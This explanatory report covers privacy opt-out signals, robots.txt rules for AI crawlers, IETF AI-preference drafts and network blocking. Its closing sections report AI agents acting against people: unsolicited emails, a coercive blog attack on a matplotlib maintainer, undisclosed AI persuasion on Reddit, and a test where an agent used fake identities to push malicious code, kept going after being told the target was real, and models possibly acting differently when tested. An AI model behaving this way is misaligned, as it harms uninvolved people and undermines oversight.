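For years, few people could send the GPC signal without installing extra software. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) put the US market share of browsers with a GPC setting, such as Firefox and Brave, below 5 per cent. Chrome, the most widely used browser, added support only in 2026, according to an updated version of *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking research.

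California's Assembly Bill 566, the Opt Me Out Act, requires any business that develops or maintains a browser to include an opt-out setting from 1 January 2027. CalPrivacy sponsored the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 8 October 2025, a year after vetoing a version that also covered mobile operating systems. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) predicted that people across the country would benefit. They will probably get the setting, since browser makers have little reason to build a separate version for one state, but a website's duty to obey it still depends on where the visitor lives.

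In August 2026 CalPrivacy's board voted unanimously to begin writing new rules on the signal. The formal process opened on 4 December, and the agency will take comments until 20 January 2027 (CalPrivacy, 2026). The rules would expressly name GPC as a valid signal and explain how it applies to cookie syncing and to profiles that use an identification number instead of a name.

Another proposed change would require businesses to honour the signal before they deploy any tracker that sells or shares data. On many sites the advertising code loads before the software that manages privacy choices, so data can leave before the site has acted on the refusal. According to Alston & Bird's *California Privacy Regulators Signal Increased Scrutiny of Opt-Out Preference Signals* (2026), researchers told the board in August that this is avoidable because the signal is available when the page starts to load.

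### How often websites comply

Researchers can test compliance by visiting websites with the signal on and recording what the browser sends and receives. They cannot see what a company does with the data after receiving it, so each study measures an observable proxy for compliance.

Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly visited 11,708 sites for *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*. They checked four kinds of privacy string, short codes in which a site records whether a visitor has opted out. Only about a third of the sites that showed evidence of selling or sharing data used any of these strings, and the method could not classify the rest. Three years after the signal became binding in California, fewer than half of the sites that used the strings recorded the opt-out in all of them: 44 per cent in December 2023, 43 per cent in February 2024 and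 45 per cent in April 2024.

Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, traced refusals beyond the website to the advertisers. They visited 7,896 popular sites four times from California in late 2025, once without opting out and once with each of three ways of refusing. With GPC on, 46.6 per cent of sites using the older type of string and 47.2 per cent of those using its replacement recorded an opt-out. Hausladen's team had found only 15 per cent for the newer string in April 2024. The samples differ, and Aziz and Wilson counted a site as compliant if any one section of the string was correct, but a rise that large probably reflects some real improvement.

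Recording the refusal achieved little if it did not reach advertisers, and 82.7 per cent of the advertisers in the sample never received either string. After an opt-out by any method, 57 to 64 per cent of sites loaded fewer tracking pixels, invisible one-dot images that report a visit, but only 5 to 7 per cent stopped loading them altogether. Some of that change would have happened anyway, because advertisements vary between visits. The law also allows a site to keep sending data if the advertiser knows of the refusal and acts as a service provider. Outsiders cannot check whether these conditions are met because the contracts are private.

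Aziz and Wilson concluded that in 2025 Californians could opt out most effectively through each website's privacy controls rather than through GPC. The best protection therefore required opting out separately on each site, which GPC was meant to make unnecessary.

In the largest recent test, in March 2026, the privacy analysis company webXray visited 7,634 popular websites from a Californian home internet address, once with GPC on and once with it off. With GPC on, 4,170 of the sites, or 55 per cent, still set advertising cookies, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The company also calculated a failure rate for each advertising firm by dividing the number of cookies it set with GPC on by the number it set with GPC off. The rate was 86 per cent for Google, 69 per cent for Meta and 50 per cent for Microsoft. These rates compare numbers of cookies, so Google's figure does not mean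 that it tracked people on 86 per cent of all websites.

Google said the audit rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding of how our products work". Microsoft said some of its cookies serve operational purposes and that it does opt people out of data sharing for personalised advertising, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds*. Meta called the audit "a marketing ploy" and argued that GPC restricts only certain uses of data and that website operators can override it.

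Meta's accusation has some basis. WebXray sells access to the full dataset, and lawyers have used its tools in litigation over tracking. Its founder, Timothy Libert, formerly led cookie policy at Google and is now a prominent critic of the company. The audit's estimate of $5.8 billion in potential fines is also weak. The figure is the 4,170 sites multiplied by the average of six past penalties, all against large companies, and one of those penalties, against Ford, concerned needless identity checks, not the signal.

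The companies have a stronger point about the law. As Aziz and Wilson note, the CCPA restricts selling and sharing personal information but not setting cookies. A company might set a cookie and then do neither, so the 55 per cent does not measure how often companies broke the law. But an advertising cookie that identifies a browser is the usual first step in tracking someone between sites, and the person who sent the refusal cannot know whether the company stopped there.

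Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026) are similarly cautious in *PrivAudit* about what cookies can prove. They ran tests from California on 998 sites in mid-2025. On the 602 subject to the CCPA, switching GPC on cut the total number of tracking cookies by 55 per cent. This is compatible with webXray's figure, which counts a site that drops half its tracking cookies as one that still sets them. Of the sites that claimed in their privacy policies to honour GPC, 39 per cent showed no reduction.

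If a Californian with the signal on visits ten randomly chosen sites from webXray's sample, they should expect five or six to set advertising cookies anyway, given the 55 per cent rate. The chance that none of the ten will set them is about one in 3,000. In practice, people return to the same few sites, so some will do much better than the average and others much worse, and very few will find out how they fared.

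### Whether the signal may be on by default

AB 566 requires browsers to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal. Most people leave defaults alone, so whether the setting starts switched on may matter more than how well the law is enforced. Suppose one person in ten turns the signal on and 45 per cent of sites honour it. Sites then honour a refusal on 4.5 per cent of all visits, and doubling compliance to 90 per cent raises this to 9 per cent. If the signal is on by default and one person in ten turns it off, the figure is 40.5 per cent with compliance still at 45 per cent.

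Colorado does not allow a browser that comes with a device to send the signal by default, even if advertisements for the operating system emphasise privacy. Software that people install themselves to protect their privacy may send it automatically. The state reasons that an opt-out should express a person's "affirmative, freely given, and unambiguous choice", and that keeping the browser that came with a phone does not. California's rule is looser, because choosing a product designed for privacy can count as making the choice.

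Zimmeck, who also helped write the GPC specification, argues that Colorado's rule is wrong and that the default should depend on what the browser maker has led customers to expect. Apple markets Safari as protecting people from tracking, so a reasonable customer expects it to refuse the sale of their data. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and on Zimmeck's reading Apple may be breaking it by leaving the signal off, while Colorado forbids Apple to turn it on by default. Under Zimmeck's proposal, only browsers marketed as protecting privacy could send the signal automatically.

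The argument is right that it is odd for the same browser to be legal or illegal depending on who installed it, but it infers what people want from marketing. Many people choose a phone for its camera or its price, and Zimmeck's test would treat them as refusing tracking even though they had never considered it. People who care about privacy but use a cheaper device would still have to find the setting. If the aim is to protect people who have never thought about the companies tracking them, the straightforward solution is to require consent before tracking, which would make the browser's default much less important.

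Sending the signal by default also carries a practical risk, as Internet Explorer 10 showed. The header is a single digit, so a website cannot tell whether a person or a manufacturer switched it on. If Safari sent it to everyone in a state that requires an affirmative choice, a website could argue that no Safari signal was valid, including those from people who would have chosen it. Zimmeck's proposal works only if regulators first settle whether default signals are valid.

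European law already requires consent before most tracking for advertising, and websites ask for it with banners. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that sites should accept machine-readable choices. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues suggest that Global Privacy Control could serve this purpose, so that people who refused once in their browser would see fewer banners.

### People without a browser to send it from

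Even full compliance would leave much of a person's data unaffected, because the signal works only where a browser sends it. California's current framework does not cover mobile apps or connected devices, although apps that communicate over the web could technically send the same signal.

A browser can attach a user's refusal to every request it makes, but the refusal may not travel with the data when AI agents pass it on. An AI assistant that books a trip, for example, may pass the traveller's details to a travel agent's software, which passes them to a hotel's. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, examined the documentation of 29 AI products from 18 companies and found that only 14 offered any way to opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising. They built working prototypes in which the refusal stays with the data from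 one agent to the next. This would help the person who instructed the assistant, but a travelling companion whose name and passport number are in the same booking would still have no setting to change.

California does have one tool that requires no contact between the person and the company. Since January 2026, residents have been able to file a single request with the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform. Since August, data brokers, which trade in information about people they have no dealings with, have had to process those requests every 45 days. More than 600 brokers have registered. About 450,000 people had used the platform by August, a little over 1 per cent of the state's population.

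The platform covers brokers, and California's rules on automated decisions cover some employers, but GPC applies only to companies that receive a request from the person's own browser. The bookkeeper's browser can send the signal to a news site, but it sends no requests to the stranger's camera glasses or the colleague's note-taker, so the bookkeeper can't use GPC to refuse them.

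## Keeping AI crawlers and browsing agents off a website

A browser can send its user's refusal with every request, but people who run websites have to post a refusal on the site and rely on visiting software to look for it. Suppose a bookkeeper publishes recipes on a small website, and software from several AI companies copies them. The bookkeeper has no account with any of those companies and never invited them.

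### What robots.txt can do

A website's robots.txt is a plain text file at its top level. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994 to guide crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, often by following links. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. The bookkeeper's file might look like this:

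```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /family/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/pancakes.html
```

The first group names the crawlers that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, use to collect training data. The slash covers every address on the site, so neither crawler should fetch anything. The second group keeps ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, out of one folder. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file does not name. Those crawlers should stay out of the drafts folder but may open the pancake page, because the longest matching rule applies.

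The sample also contains a mistake that is easy to make. A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group, so ChatGPT-User may read all the drafts.

A crawler that follows the standard fetches robots.txt first and obeys the group of rules that applies to it. It may use a saved copy, normally for up to 24 hours. If the site has no such file, the crawler may fetch anything. Ordinary browsers don't read the file.

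*RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization". The server still sends a disallowed page to anyone who requests it. Crawlers also choose their own names, so one that uses a normal browser's name escapes every group in the file. Listing a folder can backfire, because robots.txt is public and strangers can learn where to look from the line about /family/. The RFC advises owners who need real control to use a security measure such as a login.

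A website's request not to be crawled carries legal weight in the European Union, at least for AI training. EU copyright law lets anyone mine lawfully accessible content unless the rightholder has opted out in machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect those opt-outs. Most are lines in robots.txt.

### Three kinds of visitor

Training crawlers collect pages in bulk for the datasets that AI models learn from. Search crawlers index pages so that a chatbot or search engine can find them later. User-triggered agents open a page in response to a person's request, and some operate a browser, clicking links and filling in forms. The large operators use a different name for each job.

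| Operator | Training | Search | User-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | – | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Google | Google-Extended (a label in robots.txt, with no crawler of its own) | Googlebot | Google-Agent |

Separate crawler names let a site owner refuse one use and accept another. According to OpenAI, a site that blocks GPTBot can still appear in ChatGPT's search answers, but a site that blocks OAI-SearchBot is left out of those answers and can appear only as a plain link. Anthropic asks owners to repeat their rules on every subdomain. It treats a block on ClaudeBot as covering the site's future material, not what it has already collected.

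All this assumes that the bookkeeper knows the crawlers' names. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) checked the robots.txt files of 569 startup companies on 7 October 2026 for rules naming 14 AI crawlers. On 82 per cent of the sites, no rule named any of them. Only 18 sites blocked a training crawler, and 15 of those did not block the search crawlers. Three sites blocked a search crawler. Startups want strangers to find them, and the researchers run a business that measures companies' visibility in AI answers, so these figures are a poor guide to what a recipe writer or newspaper would want. By the end of 2023, nearly half of the leading news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers.

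### Which bots obey

In a controlled study, Kim and colleagues (2025) set the robots.txt rules on their own servers and measured how often bots that declare their names fetched the file and obeyed it. According to Mehri and colleagues' summary, compliance varied by category of bot and fell as the rules became stricter. The fall in compliance matters most to an owner who wants to keep bots out, because a full ban is the strictest rule.

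TollBit (2025), a company that monitors bots and helps publishers charge them, found that the share of AI bot requests bypassing robots.txt rose from 3.3 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reports that the share was 30 per cent by the last quarter of 2025, and it was as high as 42 per cent for ChatGPT-User, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

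TollBit's report on the first half of 2026 found that about 15 per cent of identified page-fetching agents in Europe had reached disallowed pages. This is lower than the earlier figures but does not show an improvement, because it seems to count agents where they counted requests. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and a bot called Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them, according to PPC Land (2026).

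Some of the rise in bypasses since 2024 reflects more sites adopting rules against bots, since a request counts as a bypass only if the site has disallowed it. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page, so its figures combine operators who broke a promise to follow robots.txt with those who never made one, including some who have openly said that the file does not bind them. TollBit also benefits if publishers conclude that robots.txt is useless, though none of this shows that the rise is imaginary.

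Anthropic has promised that all three of its bots will obey robots.txt, and the available figures suggest that it mostly keeps this promise, at least for ClaudeBot. Known Agents, a tracking service that collects data from thousands of websites, put ClaudeBot's compliance at 97.4 per cent in late October 2026 (*What is ClaudeBot?*). ClaudeBot therefore failed to comply roughly one time in 40, though some of those lapses could have occurred because the crawler was using a day-old copy of the file.

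All of these figures depend on bots identifying themselves accurately. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler, using undeclared names and changing networks (*terms.txt*, 2026). Perplexity disputed the report. In a site's server records, such traffic looks like visits from ordinary readers.

### Refusals that platforms write

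Many site owners leave robots.txt to the platform that hosts them. Marcin Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 for *Who sets the consent signal?*, and the results supported the hypothesis that most of these owners would keep the platform's default.

Opt-outs from AI training were uncommon in every country, ranging from 0.7 per cent of the German sites to 3.8 per cent of the Czech ones. Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 15 to 78 per cent of these opt-outs, depending on the country. When a platform turned the opt-out on by default, 60 to 95 per cent of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1 per cent when owners had to turn it on themselves, as with Squarespace or Cloudflare's managed version of robots.txt.

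Most of the Czech refusals come from one template. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, added a line that permits search and refuses training, apparently in one release in August or September 2026. About 38 of every 1,000 Czech sites on Lawenda's list refuse training, and about 30 of those use Shoptet's line. Without it, the Czech rate would fall from 3.8 to 0.8 per cent, close to the German rate. Only about 1 per cent of the shops had chosen a line that permits every use.

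Under such a default, shopkeepers who have never thought about AI are protected without doing anything, while those who want chatbots to know their products have to find a setting. The courts have not settled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's decision, so an AI company could challenge Shoptet's line much as advertisers challenged the signal from Internet Explorer 10.

### When a user asks for the page

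In December 2025, OpenAI removed language from its documentation that described ChatGPT-User as complying with robots.txt. It now says the file's rules "may not apply" because a user starts these visits. Perplexity takes the same view of Perplexity-User. Google's documentation says its user-triggered fetchers, which have included Google-Agent since March 2026, generally ignore the file. Anthropic lets site owners refuse Claude-User by name, but warns that their pages will then be missing when someone's question would have led to them. Anthropic's commitment to honor such refusals covers its crawlers and fetchers. It deals separately with Claude-Agent, the browser it hosts so that Claude can complete tasks for people.

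The argument for exempting AI assistants from robots.txt when they open a page at a user's request is that ordinary browsers have never consulted the file. Koster wrote the rules for programs that crawl whole sites automatically. On this view, a person who asks an assistant to open a page is a reader using a different tool, and public sites do not normally choose their readers' tools. If robots.txt applied to the assistant, someone who pasted in an address and asked for a translation could be refused a page that everyone else can read.

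The case against letting an AI assistant open pages for users on sites that have refused it is that those users often never visit the site themselves. If 1,000 people ask for a pancake recipe and the assistant opens the same site's page each time, the site's server sends out 1,000 pages, while few or none of those people see the site, its advertisements or its author's name. The owner has also named this particular agent and asked it to stay away, so the owner's wishes are clear. Anthropic's policy shows that an assistant can honour such a refusal and remain useful.

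The comparison with a browser is persuasive when the user supplies the address. It is weaker when the user asks for a pancake recipe and the software selects five sites, because the user didn't ask for any of those sites in particular. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT-User does not separate the two cases, so a site owner cannot allow it to translate a page the user chose but block it from summarising recipes on pages the software chose. OpenAI also says that robots.txt rules "may not apply", so the owner can't tell in advance whether a rule will work.

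Visits by AI agents that act on websites, for example by filling in forms, rose by 7,851 per cent in a year, according to figures from the security firm HUMAN reported in Fortune (2026). The starting point must have been low, because training crawlers still made up 67.5 per cent of AI-driven traffic.

These agents are at least becoming easier to recognise. Simon Willison, a software developer, found that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests cryptographically, so a site can check the signature against a public key to confirm the visitor is genuine. The owner can use the signature to identify the agent reliably and block it, though the signature does not oblige the agent to leave.

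### The IETF's attempt at a common signal

A robots.txt rule covers only whether a crawler may fetch a page, but the owner may care more about how the page is used afterwards. In January 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences working group to let publishers state which uses of their material they accept. The group called for final objections in September 2025 and received fundamental ones.

The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) gives the main objection to refusing "AI" as a category, which is that AI "is at its heart a technique, not a purpose". Search engines use AI throughout their systems, and translation and accessibility tools use it too, so refusing "AI" would be like refusing any software written in a particular programming language. Publishers have better reason to care whether someone trains a model on their articles or shows readers a summary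 in place of a link.

The group had already split before September over whether publishers should be able to refuse the use of their pages in AI systems after training, for example when a chatbot reads an article to answer a question. The two sides' positions "proved to be irreconcilable", according to Open Future (2026), a policy organisation that employs one of the editors. The editors kept a broad category for such uses in the draft. After the failed call, they proposed three narrower categories: producing foundation models, AI output, and search that links to the source and shows only verbatim excerpts. In November 2025 the group described itself as "back to square one", according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025). By March 2026 the chairs were removing contentious terms so that the group could agree on a minimal version.

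The 19 August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has two categories left, training and search, and opens with a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. The bookkeeper could write `train-ai=n, search=y` to refuse training and accept search listings. The search category excludes summaries but lets a search engine train models on the recipes if it uses those models only for search. The draft no longer has a category for AI answers, so if an assistant read the pancake page and summarised it, the bookkeeper's preference would be "unknown". Keller and Thomson take no position on what a recipient should do in that case, and they leave recipients free to decide whether to follow any preference at all.

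So the group has postponed the question on which OpenAI and Anthropic disagree. Even so, since 30 October 2026 Anthropic has been honouring a "no AI training" signal that follows a draft based on the group's unfinished work, rolling it out across its services over time. A rule that names ClaudeBot still takes priority. The bookkeeper can now use one general line instead of a list of names, at least for operators that choose to read it.

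### Blocking at the network

An owner who does not want to depend on goodwill can have a company such as Cloudflare block crawlers and agents. Cloudflare's network sits between visitors and more than a fifth of web domains, so it can reject a request before it reaches the site. In *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026), Cloudflare offered all customers, including those on its free plan, separate controls for search, agent and training traffic. It also announced that, from 15 September 2026, it would by default block training and agent bots from pages with advertisements on newly added domains. Its reasoning is that owners who place advertisements want people to see them.

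Blocking crawlers through a service like Cloudflare is the cheapest dependable option for a small site, and it works even on agents whose operators consider them exempt from robots.txt. But it can also block search engines. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* announced that customers who block training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot, because these crawlers combine training with search. Existing customers could opt out before the change took effect. A bookkeeper who clicks "block training" to protect some recipes, and misses that detail, could have their site disappear from Google.

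For Google's crawler, robots.txt gives site owners a finer choice than a network block does. Refusing Google-Extended in the file restricts some uses of a site's pages in Google's AI models but lets Googlebot keep indexing them. A network block can only admit or reject the whole visit. Cloudflare wants operators to run separate crawlers for separate purposes, but until Google does so, small sites that block training at the network level will also block search indexing.

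The best evidence on lost readers comes from a study of news publishers that used robots.txt to block AI crawlers. PPC Land reports that the researchers, at Rutgers and Wharton, found that these publishers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, and that the loss was visible in records of human browsing. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) describes the study, by Zhao and Berman, as a comparison of large news publishers that block with those that do not. Nobody has measured the effect on small sites. A recipe site might lose more if people find it through search, or almost nothing if its readers are friends who already know the address.

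### People who appear on someone else's site

Everything so far assumes that the person who objects runs the website. But the bookkeeper might sing in a choir whose website shows a photograph of the members with their names. The bookkeeper cannot edit the choir's robots.txt, just as the millions of people with posts and pictures on large platforms cannot edit those platforms' files. Badii (2025) points out in *AI Preferences Signaling*, an individual submission to the IETF group, that a site's administrator usually controls the opt-out for everyone's material and may give contributors no way to express a different wish. The European copyright opt-out doesn't help the bookkeeper much either, because it belongs to the rightholder, who for a photograph is usually the photographer.

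In practice, a bookkeeper whose photograph is on a choir's website has to ask whoever runs the site for help. The most useful request is to remove the photograph or put it behind a login, because that works on every visitor. A new line in robots.txt would not prevent user-triggered agents from opening the page when someone asks a chatbot about the bookkeeper by name, and it would publicly reveal the folder's location. European data protection law also lets people object to some uses of their personal data and ask for its erasure, with exceptions, for example for journalism. The bookkeeper would have to make these requests separately to the choir and to each AI company.

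The recipe site's owner only has to edit one file, but if other people's pages mention you, you have to find each page and persuade its owner to exclude crawlers. Even if every owner agrees, copies that crawlers made earlier may survive. The IETF draft allows several parties to state preferences about the same file, with the most restrictive prevailing, which could in principle give a photographed person a say. But a preference in robots.txt counts only as the server's, so the person in the picture would need another way to attach one.

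### Researchers and disabled readers

Opt-outs can also burden people who have nothing to do with AI companies. Badii argues that opt-outs could restrict researchers, archives and disabled people, and that site owners may refuse uses they have no legal right to forbid. A university that cannot afford a lawyer may avoid material it was entitled to study.

There is good evidence that blocking AI crawlers harms researchers and archives. Many of them rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit collection of web pages that AI developers also use for training, so site owners who want to stop the developers block its crawler, CCBot. Lawenda found CCBot blocked on 18 to 53 per cent of the sites that refused AI crawlers by name, depending on the country. This affected his own research, because sites that block CCBot rarely enter the collection, and lists of sites drawn from it missed about a third of Slovak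 opt-outs. Badii adds that anti-bot defences, which site owners use in place of robots.txt, blocked the 2024 End of Term Archive from some US government websites. Since robots.txt identifies crawlers by name, site owners could use it to admit individual archives, but few will know that these archives exist.

The harm to disabled readers is plausible, though Badii does not measure it. Conventional screen readers read a page aloud through the visitor's own browser and ignore robots.txt, so an opt-out does not affect them. It can affect assistants that fetch the page themselves, for example to describe its pictures to a blind user. If a site refuses Claude-User, Claude would not retrieve the page, while ChatGPT might. The IETF's August draft lets search services translate titles and excerpts or convert them to speech, which helps people find a page but does little for someone who needs help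 with the full page.

Network blocks threaten these readers' access more than robots.txt does. Cloudflare's agent category includes assistants that drive a browser on a person's behalf, and a disabled person may use one because the site is hard to navigate. On a newly added domain with advertisements, the default would block that person along with the recipe summarisers.

Badii would solve this by letting people use general-purpose tools for their own lawful activities regardless of a site's stated preferences. That would protect the blind reader, but it would also give every user-triggered agent the exemption that OpenAI claims. A narrower rule could admit an agent that adapts a page for one person and keeps nothing. Cloudflare is building similar controls, including an "immediate" level for bots that interact with a page but don't store or reuse any of it. The scheme relies on operators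 to declare honestly what they keep, and Cloudflare's penalty for abusing the signals is to withdraw a bot's verified status.

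## AI agents that write to strangers

A website owner can post a refusal in a file where crawlers look for it. Email inboxes, discussion forums and open-source software projects, whose volunteers review code in public, have no such file. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, have written to people in all three. The recipients in the four cases below had not agreed to deal with an AI, and some were much more likely than others to find out that they were dealing with one.

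### Thank-you emails from AI Village

On 25 December 2025 Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received an email praising decades of his work. The sender was Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model running as an agent in AI Village. In this public project, the organisation Sage gives AI models their own computers and email accounts, sets them a goal and lets anyone watch. The goal that day was to do random acts of kindness.

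The email carried the model's name, so Pike knew at once that a machine had written it. He had not given the agent his address. Willison reconstructed the episode from AI Village's logs and found that the agent had taken the address from the public record of a code change. The logs also show that the agent planned to check that its count of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59.

Deleting such an email takes seconds, but Pike's furious public reply was about more than lost time. AI Village wrote in its own summary, quoted by the Linux news site It's FOSS, that the agents had interpreted kindness as "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". After complaints from other recipients, including Dan Abramov, known for his work on the web library React, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python, the agents turned to designing an opt-in platform.

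Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, publicly acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the value of watching agents pursue open-ended goals, Gizmodo reported. He also said that Sage had changed the agents' standing instructions to forbid unsolicited emails. A few complaints thus protected everyone the agents might have written to next, whereas an ordinary unsubscribe link protects only the person who uses it. It helped that the complainants were famous and the operator was easy to find. An unknown programmer would probably have deleted the same email, and the agents would have carried on.

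Machine-written messages to strangers are not new. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* notes that in the 1980s Pike himself helped build a program that posted to online discussion groups under an invented name and fooled many readers. That program posted in public groups, whereas the AI Village agents could look up a stranger's private address and write to them personally.

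### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-hosting site GitHub submitted a small performance improvement to the project. The submission addressed a task labelled "Good first issue", which marks simple jobs for newcomers. According to PC Gamer, matplotlib had reserved the task for human contributors.

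Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping. Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed crustacean emoji in the account's profile, a hint at OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own computer.

Closing the submission took Shambaugh very little effort, and nearly all of the exit cost came afterwards. A personal attack was now on the public web, and he had to spend time documenting what had happened. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute and attributed sentences to him that he had never written. It admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI agents, and in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* he guessed that a chatbot the journalists had asked for quotes could not open the page and made some up. If he is right, the block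 contributed to the false quotes. He had tried to remove it, without success.

Anthropic (2026) treats the blog post as an agent's attempt to coerce a maintainer into reversing a decision. That reading depends on nobody having told the agent to write it. The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment testing whether it could contribute to scientific software. According to the statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the agent had its own accounts on an isolated machine. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why they left it running for six days after the attack.

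Shambaugh had nobody to send a refusal to, because the operator was hidden and each model provider saw only part of the agent's activity. GitHub hosted both the account and the blog, so it was the only identifiable company that could have removed both.

### Undisclosed comments on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which had 3.8 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Ho (2025) reported that researchers at the University of Zurich had used multiple accounts to post AI-written comments there over several months without disclosing it. The accounts made more than a thousand comments, some written in the voice of a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

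The people who argued with these accounts could not refuse to take part, because they did not know they were in a study. The forum's users found out in April 2025, when the researchers notified the moderators, who told them. By then the researchers had already used the time people spent replying and whatever they had revealed about themselves.

The community's rules already forbade undisclosed AI content, and the moderators wrote in a post preserved in AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) that they would have declined if the researchers had asked. Getting individual consent from 3.8 million people is impractical, but the researchers could have sent one message to the moderators, who can answer on the forum's behalf.

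Telling individual users could have ruined the study, since people argue differently with a machine they know to be a machine. That justifies withholding the information from users, but not from the moderators. The researchers could also have recruited volunteers or tested AI arguments on people outside the forum.

Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and issued formal legal demands against the researchers. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning. The researchers later dropped their plan to publish. These consequences may discourage other researchers from running similar experiments, but they came too late to give users a choice about taking part in this one.

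### A security test that reached a real maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran the agents in the most serious case. In a July 2026 exercise, the agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. UK AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities.

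UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybertesting exercise in which agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst of them, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it.

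The maintainer appeared to be dealing with ordinary human contributors. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake", made a show of fixing them and tried to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A member of the public examined the code in an isolated environment. The maintainer never accepted the code, which protected the project, but the agent kept going until it reached the run's length limit. Several people had to spend time working out what they were looking at.

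UK AISI accepted responsibility. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service. UK AISI found no evidence of harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

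### Telling the agent that the target was real

During the exercise, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the test, so it might have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated websites, so that nothing reached a real person.

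On long tasks, an agent works from a written summary of what it has done. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When they let the agent continue, it went on attacking in every replay, including those with all 16 additions. In separate trials, they asked the model about the situation instead. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, the agent still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

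A stranger's refusal gives an agent roughly the same information as those additions did, that there is a person here who does not want to be involved. The replays suggest that an agent can have that information, answer correctly when asked about it, and still carry on. They come from hacking exercises with the safety filters off, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent drafting sales emails would ignore a "no". The explicit instruction stopped 22 of the 25 attacks, so telling an agent to stop has some effect, but it is a poor safeguard when the consequences are serious.

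Other models showed the same gap between answers and conduct. Of the seven models in the replays, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not continue the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

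Newer Anthropic models attacked much less. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. UK AISI cannot rule out that these models recognised they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour. If they did, the improvement might not protect people who encounter them outside a test.

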